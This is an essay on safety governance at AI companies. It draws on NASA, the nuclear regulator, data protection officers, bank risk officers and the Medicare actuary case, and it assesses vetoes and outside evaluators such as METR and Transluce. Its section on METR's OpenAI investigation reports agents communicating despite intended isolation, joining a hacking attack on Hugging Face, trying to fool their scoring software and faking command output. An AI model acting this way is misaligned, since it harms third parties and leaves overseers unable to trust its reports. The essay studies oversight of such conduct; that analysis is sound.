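"I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not qualify. The third condition would help an AI safety tester who disputes a dozen figures a year, because it would show which disputes she wanted senior managers to decide. NASA's current rules for space-flight projects call for the two sides to write a joint paper, when time permits, with the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations. A senior manager then doesn't have to rely on one side's summary of the other's case.

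It is hard to tell how much safer these arrangements made the shuttle. SpaceRef reported that a task group reviewing NASA's preparations for returning to flight judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, but the group made that judgment before anyone could see the results. NASA's slides mention numerous cases in which a dissent led to safety improvements, though that is the agency's own account. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 68% chance of completing 22 more safely even if nothing had improved. NASA had also added cameras and a way to inspect the shuttle in orbit, so a better record would not have shown which change caused it.

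The arrangement has at least lasted. A 2018 review included a proposal to narrow the scope of technical authority, but after considering comments NASA kept the existing scope and the independent funding (*BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). It also decided to improve the dissent process, which it updated and renamed "Formal Dissent" in August 2020 (NASA, 2023).

### A written objection at the nuclear regulator

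The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. It expects employees who think it has made a technical mistake to raise this with their supervisor first. If that doesn't settle the matter, they can take it to another manager under an open-door policy or use one of two formal procedures. These are "non-concurrence", for objecting to a draft, and the "differing professional opinion", for challenging a position the agency has already adopted. Contractors can also use the second procedure, which covers technical, legal and policy questions (NRC, 2015).

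A case from 2008 shows the steps. An NRC employee named Architzel objected to how the agency was closing Generic Safety Issue 191, which concerned debris that could block emergency cooling water after a pipe burst. NRC records show that he filed his opinion on 6 October and the agency accepted it the same day. On 4 November a senior manager, Leeds, appointed a panel to review it. The panel sent Leeds its report on 19 March 2009, and he sent Architzel a decision on 27 May. The file also contains a document from July about an appeal. Appeals normally go to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official.

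Architzel waited 233 days for a decision. The rules then in force (NRC, 2004) set a limit of 120 days but allowed extensions for complex cases. They also provided for action on objections that seemed to involve immediate danger to the public, since a plant may be running while the panel works.

The procedure moved faster in 2017, when staff objected to the agency's approval of requests from a plant's owner. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making*, the panel reported on 5 June, the manager decided on 28 June, and the agency published the objections, the panel's report and the decision on 21 July. Anyone could then compare the panel's findings with the manager's decision. The file on Architzel's case appears to have become public only in April 2010, through a freedom-of-information request.

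The process still favours management. The person objecting can nominate only one of the panel's three or more members, so the others can always outvote her nominee. The panel only advises the manager who decides, and that manager may also run the office whose work is in dispute. In 2017 the deciding manager was the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which licenses reactors.

Staff have complained about the procedures too, and the NRC collected their concerns and drafted recommendations to address the most common ones. NRC (2023) introduced a "rapid resolution process" and new timeliness targets. It also allowed deputy directors to decide cases, which may speed them up but gives the decision to someone who reports to the director.

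Few people use the formal routes. A chart from the NRC shows at most 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019. Informal talks may settle most disputes, or staff may think that filing is risky or pointless. The chart doesn't show why the number is low, but it does suggest that a company could give its staff a similar right without creating an unmanageable amount of paperwork.

That right is the power to require a written answer, which no staff body at the five AI companies compared earlier had under its company's safety framework. Architzel could not make Leeds agree with him, but Leeds had to read three colleagues' assessment of the objection and record his reasons in writing, where a later critic could check them.

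### Data protection officers

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, public bodies and many companies must appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it obeys the law and deals with the regulator. Article 38 requires the employer to provide resources and access to data, and to involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data. The employer may not tell the officer how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

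The GDPR's ban on instructing data protection officers matters because a manager can often get the answer he wants without threatening anyone's job. He might tell a specialist to leave a topic out of her report, or to use a test that the product is sure to pass. The ban makes such orders to an officer unlawful, so she can refuse them without proving that anyone meant to punish her.

The other protections are weaker than they look. Taïeb notes in *Determining the reporting line of the DPO* that the regulation doesn't specify what form the reporting line must take. One organisation might give its officer a monthly meeting with the chief executive, and another might only let her send an annual report. The officer also can't stop the organisation from using data, though she can bring a problem to the regulator.

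The GDPR forbids employers from dismissing a data protection officer "for performing his tasks", but they can still dismiss an officer for other reasons. This leads to the same arguments about motive that followed OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. These arguments can take years. In Liechtenstein, a dispute over an officer's dismissal went to the Supreme Court, and the State Court then set aside the Supreme Court's decision as arbitrary, according to the University of Liechtenstein's *Written Observations* (2025), one side's submission in the case. The dispute then went to the EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market law for Liechtenstein, Iceland and Norway.

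German law goes further and allows dismissal only for a serious reason, whether or not the dismissal has to do with the officer's work. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), as long as national law doesn't keep an unsuitable officer in the job. It also ruled that officers have a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. A similar rule for AI companies would probably have disqualified Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's chief science officer while he was responsible for carrying out its safety policy.

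### What happened at banks with strong risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer measures how much the bank could lose and tries to keep its traders and lenders within limits. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let researchers test whether the officer's position in the company mattered.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) collected data on how 372 American banks were run at the end of 2006 and measured the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. They had data on reporting lines for only 85 of the banks, mostly large ones. Seven of these had a risk officer who reported directly to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The other 72 had neither arrangement.

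After adjusting for size, capital, lending and other differences, the researchers found that returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. The shares of the 85 banks lost 26% on average. If $100 invested in a bank with neither arrangement fell by that much, to $74, the smallest of these estimates imply that the same investment would have ended at about $98 where the officer reported to the board and $46 where the officer reported to the chief executive.

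These effects are huge, but they come from only 13 banks. If one of the seven banks with a line to the board had done 70 points better for an unrelated reason, the group's average would have risen by 10 points. The pattern also appeared in the banks' profits, and it held after the researchers adjusted for how each bank had fared in the 1998 financial crisis. That makes a fluke less likely, but all these results come from the same few banks.

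Rank and committees seemed to matter less. A risk officer's seat on the executive board had no significant effect on returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often. Aebi and colleagues estimated that a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to cancel out the disadvantage.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each company's risk function on six points:

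- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They did not score the reporting line, so their work doesn't test the main finding of Aebi and colleagues. Their main measure was "tail risk", a bank's average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks whose risk functions scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis, a typical gap between banks, had 10.64% lower tail risk during it. Across 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. The average loss on the worst days was 4.7%, so the reduction would bring it to roughly 4.1% to 4.4%.

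### Did the officers make the banks safer?

Banks with strong risk officers may lose less in a crisis only because cautious banks are more likely to choose such officers. In an invented market, 100 cautious banks each lose 20% in a crisis and 100 bold banks each lose 50%. Risk officers have no effect on these losses, but 80 of the cautious banks and 20 of the bold ones have strong officers. Banks with strong officers then lose 26% on average, and the others lose 44%. A researcher who can't observe caution would wrongly conclude that strong officers reduce a bank's losses by 18 percentage points.

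There is some evidence that real banks behave like this. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the worst losses in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. This suggests that some banks have a lasting taste for risk and choose their risk officers to match.

Ellul and Yerramilli got the 13.2% figure by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any part of its culture that stays the same. But a bank that becomes more careful might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they acknowledged that cause and effect were very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues were even less able to separate them, because they found nothing that changed a bank's reporting line without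 affecting its returns in some other way.

The correlation could also understate the effect. Banks with large derivatives operations and less capital tended to have stronger risk functions, perhaps because they needed them more. If riskier banks hire better risk officers, a simple comparison between banks will make those officers look less effective than they are.

Because a direct line to the board costs little, the findings are enough to justify trying one at an AI company, but they don't show how much difference it would make. Aebi and colleagues also warned that strong risk control may reduce performance in normal times, and Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between it and share returns outside the crisis years. Executives who haven't yet had a disaster may therefore see a strong safety officer as only a cost.

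### The Medicare estimate that Congress didn't get

In 2003 Congress was considering a bill to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Congress had estimated the cost at $400 billion over ten years. On 11 June Richard Foster, chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, estimated it at $551.5 billion, about 38% more.

That month Foster shared his analysis with a White House health adviser and a budget official, according to California Healthline's *CMS Chief Actuary Says White House Had His Cost Estimates*. Congressional staff also asked for his figures, but the agency's administrator, Thomas Scully, threatened to fire him if he provided them. Congress passed the bill without the figures, and the administration afterwards published its own estimate of $534 billion.

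Foster had the kind of job protection that AI safety staff lack. Under the Social Security Act, the administrator can remove the chief actuary only for cause. But the same act places the actuary under the administrator's direct authority, so Foster reported to Scully, who wanted the figure kept quiet. Disobeying Scully's order might have counted as cause for removing him.

Foster later told a House committee that he "wasn't afraid of getting fired". He had planned to resign in protest until his staff talked him out of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Secrecy Is Called Unethical*. If so, even complete job security would not have been enough, and he also needed a right, or better still a duty, to give Congress his estimate. The health department's inspector general examined whether the actuary had an independent legal obligation to do so. *Statement of Dara Corrigan* presents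 the findings, which confirmed that the agency had failed to provide estimates Congress had requested.

Republicans replied that the law required Congress to use the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates, which were consistently much lower. That is a fair point about the official budget, and Foster could have been wrong, but it doesn't explain why members of Congress should not have seen both estimates before they voted.

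Federal law bars an agency from paying the salary of an official who stops another employee from communicating with Congress. In September 2004 the GAO, Congress's auditor, applied this rule to Scully and concluded that he should repay about half of his $145,600 salary, according to California Healthline's *Former CMS Administrator Tom Scully Should Have To Return Half of Salary*. The finding came too late to help, because he had already left the agency and the drug bill had been law for nine months.

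### Unsettled standards and company secrets

AI companies could copy most of these rules, but some would work less well there. A NASA engineer who refuses a waiver can point to a written standard that existed before the dispute. AI safety staff often have to design the test, choose the threshold and interpret the result themselves, sometimes for an ability that no earlier model had, so an executive who disagrees can more plausibly say the standard is wrong. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing on the test and the threshold before anyone sees the model's score.

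AI companies also have less time before a release. GPT-4o, for example, was tested in a single week. A panel that took 120 days would often report after the model was out. It could still correct a system card or change the rules for the next model, but it would have to work within days to affect the release itself.

Secrecy makes publication harder at an AI company. The nuclear regulator is a public body, and outside engineers can often judge its reasoning from published files. Congress had its own budget office to estimate the cost of the drug bill. If an AI model is unreleased, outsiders would have to trust the panel's account of the tests. The company could still publish the disputed number, the panel's conclusion and the executive's reasons.

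| Mechanism | Evidence from other fields | What differs in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from removal | EU law protects data protection officers, but disputes over motive can take years. It did not get Foster's estimate to Congress. | Most safety staff have no such protection, and a company can cite a breach of secrecy that outsiders can't check. |
| Reporting line to the top | Aebi and colleagues found much better crisis returns at seven banks whose risk officer reported to the board. Caution may explain part of this. | Directors may lack the expertise or staff to judge a technical dispute. |
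| Duty to answer | The nuclear regulator has given written decisions on staff objections. Its records don't show how much safer this made reactors. | Release decisions can take weeks, less time than the regulator's procedure. |
| Power to stop | NASA's technical authority can refuse waivers. Too few shuttle flights followed to measure the effect. | There are few settled standards to enforce, so executives can dispute the standard itself. |
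| Publication | The nuclear regulator's 2017 file let outsiders compare the panel's report with the decision. | Outsiders can't repeat tests on unreleased models, and some details would help competitors or attackers. |

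## Should safety staff hold a veto, and could outside evaluators replace it?

A company and the public can agree on how dangerous a model is and still want different decisions, because the company collects much of the gain from a launch while outsiders would suffer most of the harm. This is the best argument for letting safety staff block a release or a training run. But a veto would also stop some safe models, and executives could give it to someone who would never use it. Outside evaluators gained much more access to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but they depend on the companies for that access and have no power to stop either one.

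### A 1% chance of losing $100 billion

The argument for a veto rests on three premises:

1. Safety staff know the evidence about a model's dangers better than the people who decide on its release.
2. Executives gain from launching, through revenue, the share price and their position against competitors.
3. People outside the company would bear much of the harm if the launch went wrong.

Someone who profits from a launch and bears little of the harm if it goes wrong will probably approve launches too often. Supporters of a veto conclude that a person who knows the evidence and gains less from the launch should be able to block it.

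Suppose everyone at a company agrees that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The company would earn $200 million by launching and would bear $5 billion of the loss if it occurred. Its expected loss is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, so launching leaves it $150 million better off on average. The expected loss for society as a whole is $1 billion, five times the $200 million the company would earn.

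Better science would not end this dispute. The company does better by launching unless the risk is above 4%, since 4% of $5 billion is $200 million. If nobody else benefits from the model, society does better by holding it back whenever the risk is above 0.2%. New tests that moved the estimate from 1% to 2%, or down to 0.5%, would not change which decision either the company or society prefers.

The example leaves out the model's customers. If they would gain more than $800 million, launching would be better for society even at a 1% risk. A safety officer who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product might give those gains too little weight. Many safety staff own shares in their company, so the second premise applies to them as well.

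Lawmakers could try to change the company's incentives through liability, without creating a veto. If the company had to pay for $20 billion of the damage, its expected loss would equal its gain, and it would have no reason to launch. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability works worst for the largest disasters.

### What a veto could get wrong

A veto would stop many safe models. Suppose one model in every 100 would cause the $100 billion loss, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 30% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, the test would flag about 31, and about 30 of those would be safe. A flagged model would have only a 3% chance of being dangerous, which is below the company's 4% cut-off, so executives would still want to launch it. Blocking all 31 would cost the company about $6 billion but prevent an expected $90 billion of losses.

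A veto could therefore be worth having even if it were wrong 30 times out of 31. But blocking every flagged model would do more harm than good if each were worth more than about $3 billion to the company and its customers combined, and a successful general-purpose model might well be worth that much. A veto that only delays a model until staff can run a better test would sacrifice far less value than one that cancels it.

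A safety officer with a veto would also be deciding whether a 1% risk is acceptable for a public that didn't elect her. Executives already make this decision, and they have more to gain from accepting the risk. The board could hold her to account by setting the maximum acceptable risk in advance, requiring her to give written reasons and keeping the power to overrule her.

Executives may object that a veto would let less careful rivals gain ground. If holding a model back removes a 1% risk but raises the chance of a disaster caused by a rival by more than one percentage point, the veto leaves everyone less safe. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it dropped its promise to pause. Outsiders can't easily check such a claim, because they would also have to estimate the risk from the rival's models. Every company can also make the same claim about its rivals. A few weeks' delay is unlikely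 to shift much business. A law that gave every large developer's safety officer the same veto would also remove much of the disadvantage, though not against developers in other countries. OpenAI's September proposal for vetoes over training runs suggests it did not think competition ruled them out.

A veto held by a safety officer who defers to executives could be worse than no veto, because the company could tell the public that its head of safety had approved the model. Having the board appoint her and requiring good cause to dismiss her would help. But executives would still control the staff and computing power she needs to find a danger.

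A veto that covered only releases would also not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the research model that played the largest part existed only inside OpenAI. To deal with that kind of danger, the officer would need a say before large training runs, hacking tests and internal use. One person couldn't examine all of these, but she could approve general rules for most, decide on the few most dangerous herself, and leave sudden alarms to the staff on call.

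### Making executives sign

A company could also adopt a default hold, under which the safety officer's objection would block a model's release unless the chief executive signed an override stating the objection and the reasons for going ahead. At Thiokol, such a rule would have made it harder for managers to present their own decision as an engineering finding.

An executive who cared only about the company's money would sign the override in the invented example, because launching would still leave the company $150 million ahead. But if the signed record led a court to make the company pay for $25 billion of the damage instead of $5 billion, the expected loss would rise to $250 million, and the company would do better to wait. Executives would then have a reason to talk the officer out of objecting before she wrote anything down. Overrides could also become routine, though publishing the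 number each year would make that easy to notice.

An automatic appeal sends the safety officer's objection straight to the board, which decides instead of the chief executive. The company cannot launch the model until the directors decide. If the rules let the launch go ahead after a deadline, a slow board would in effect approve it. Directors who thought only of the company's profits would decide the same way as the executives. OpenAI's directors, who must consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, ought to count the whole $1 billion.

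With published dissent, executives can launch whenever they choose, but the company publishes the officer's objection alongside the system card so that customers, insurers and legislators can react. This would be the easiest design for a company to accept, but the objection would appear too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. The officer might also have to leave out the details that made her case convincing.

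A default hold with an automatic appeal seems the best of these options for major releases. It leaves the final decision with the board and does little harm when the executives' reasons are good. For training runs, where a board may be too slow, the staff on call would probably have to start the hold.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

All of these designs depend on the company's own staff to find the danger and object. Outsiders may see mistakes that insiders miss, and they don't need the executives' approval to keep their jobs. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Insiders can be wrong about their own evidence, which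 weakens the first premise of the argument for a veto.

OpenAI gave outsiders much closer access after the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, gives their findings and the terms they worked under.

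The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the software that would score them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that software worked. Agents also faked the output of some of their own commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The faking the investigators saw was all small in scale, but they could not rule out having missed some.

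METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. These covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes were adequate, so the investigators could not judge the company's response.

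OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice and provided more data to fill gaps the team had pointed out. The six days mattered because the investigators learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

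OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The investigators may also have held back without anyone asking them to. They acknowledged that their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their choices in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR similarly acknowledged that in its early 2026 study of several companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but evaluators who need another invitation may be quicker to judge an unflattering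 claim weak.

### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

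The comparison with bank supervision is generous to AI companies, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May shows that these ties don't prevent it from disagreeing in public, but they are still a reason to want more than one evaluator.

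Anthropic has largely kept its promise so far, with one organisation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

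Those terms took some negotiation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and cites a source who said Anthropic became more open during the talks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

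METR also can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, which is among the company's most valuable secrets. But the dispute at OpenAI centred on architectures that make a model's reasoning harder to read. If Anthropic adopted one, METR might notice that the model wrote down less of its reasoning, but it couldn't examine the cause.

OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix findings before publication, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is sensible for a security flaw, but less so for a finding that the company has overstated its safety. On 16 November it named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

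- Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR is to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
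- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than assessment.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms and states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff were to start six weeks of work in early December. They can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce may tell the public about any refusal. But Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Outsiders have no other way to test these models, one of which led the attack on Hugging Face.

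One strength of Transluce's agreement, however, is that the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise disputes with the committee directly. The evaluators can therefore give evidence to people who can halt a release, without needing an executive to pass it on.

By December, OpenAI had not delivered the access that Altman promised. The company told NPR that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected the relationships to deepen. It described the November agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's broader promise and worried that the company was backing away from it.

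### Audit laws and the White House accord

Companies that voluntarily let outside evaluators test their models have no obligation to act on the findings, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out. The article reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI but could not properly check the final version of the model's safeguards.

From January 2028, Illinois's AI law SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). A company could then no longer avoid an audit by withdrawing its invitation. But the company will still hire the auditor, who may hope to be hired again, and the public will see only a summary. Because a compliance audit checks whether a company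 has followed the rules, including its own framework, it may also miss a danger that the framework doesn't cover.

Other rules may go further. MINT Research notes that companies signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time. According to Lau and colleagues, the rewritten FRONTIER Act in Congress would add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, but it was still a draft in December.

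Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent evaluations. Anthropic said the companies pledged to "partner with" outside auditors or evaluators, which suggests that each would choose its own. OpenAI could cite the accord as a public commitment in November, but it could apparently comply by giving evaluators much less access than Altman had promised.

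| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | What evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | No fee; OpenAI supplied free model use | OpenAI invited METR | Messages and transcripts from one incident | Answers to seven questions, after redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR runs on donations; Anthropic supplies laptops and offices | Anthropic | Roughly what risk staff see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or architecture | Findings without approval, after narrow redactions |
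| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents | Findings on released models only, after redactions |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer, presumably | Developer | Unclear | Developer publishes a summary |
| White House accord | Unclear | Each company, presumably | Unclear | Unclear |

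### Why evaluators still need employees

Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems still need to know where to look. Suppose a company has carried out 200 training runs, one of which contains a serious failure, and the evaluators have time to examine ten. Choosing at random gives them a 5% chance of finding it. If an employee tells them the failure is in one of 20 particular runs, their chance rises to 50%.

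Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same point about OpenAI's programme in an NPR report. She said employees "help you find your blind spots", but only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to them. None could read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

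Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo, an outside assessor, can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo can still use an employee's tip to work out which records to request, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them.

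Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR. METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews. Privacy matters most to an employee who thinks her manager has misread a test, because she may not speak frankly if he could find out what she said.

Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that close communication with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation had been "essential to building trust". Whatever the reason for Korbak's dismissal, anyone who now deals with METR on OpenAI's behalf has cause to be more careful. US law gives such conversations so little protection that even a good access agreement can leave evaluators with plenty of files and nobody willing to explain them. Illinois could reduce that problem before its audits begin in 2028 by protecting staff who answer an auditor's questions.
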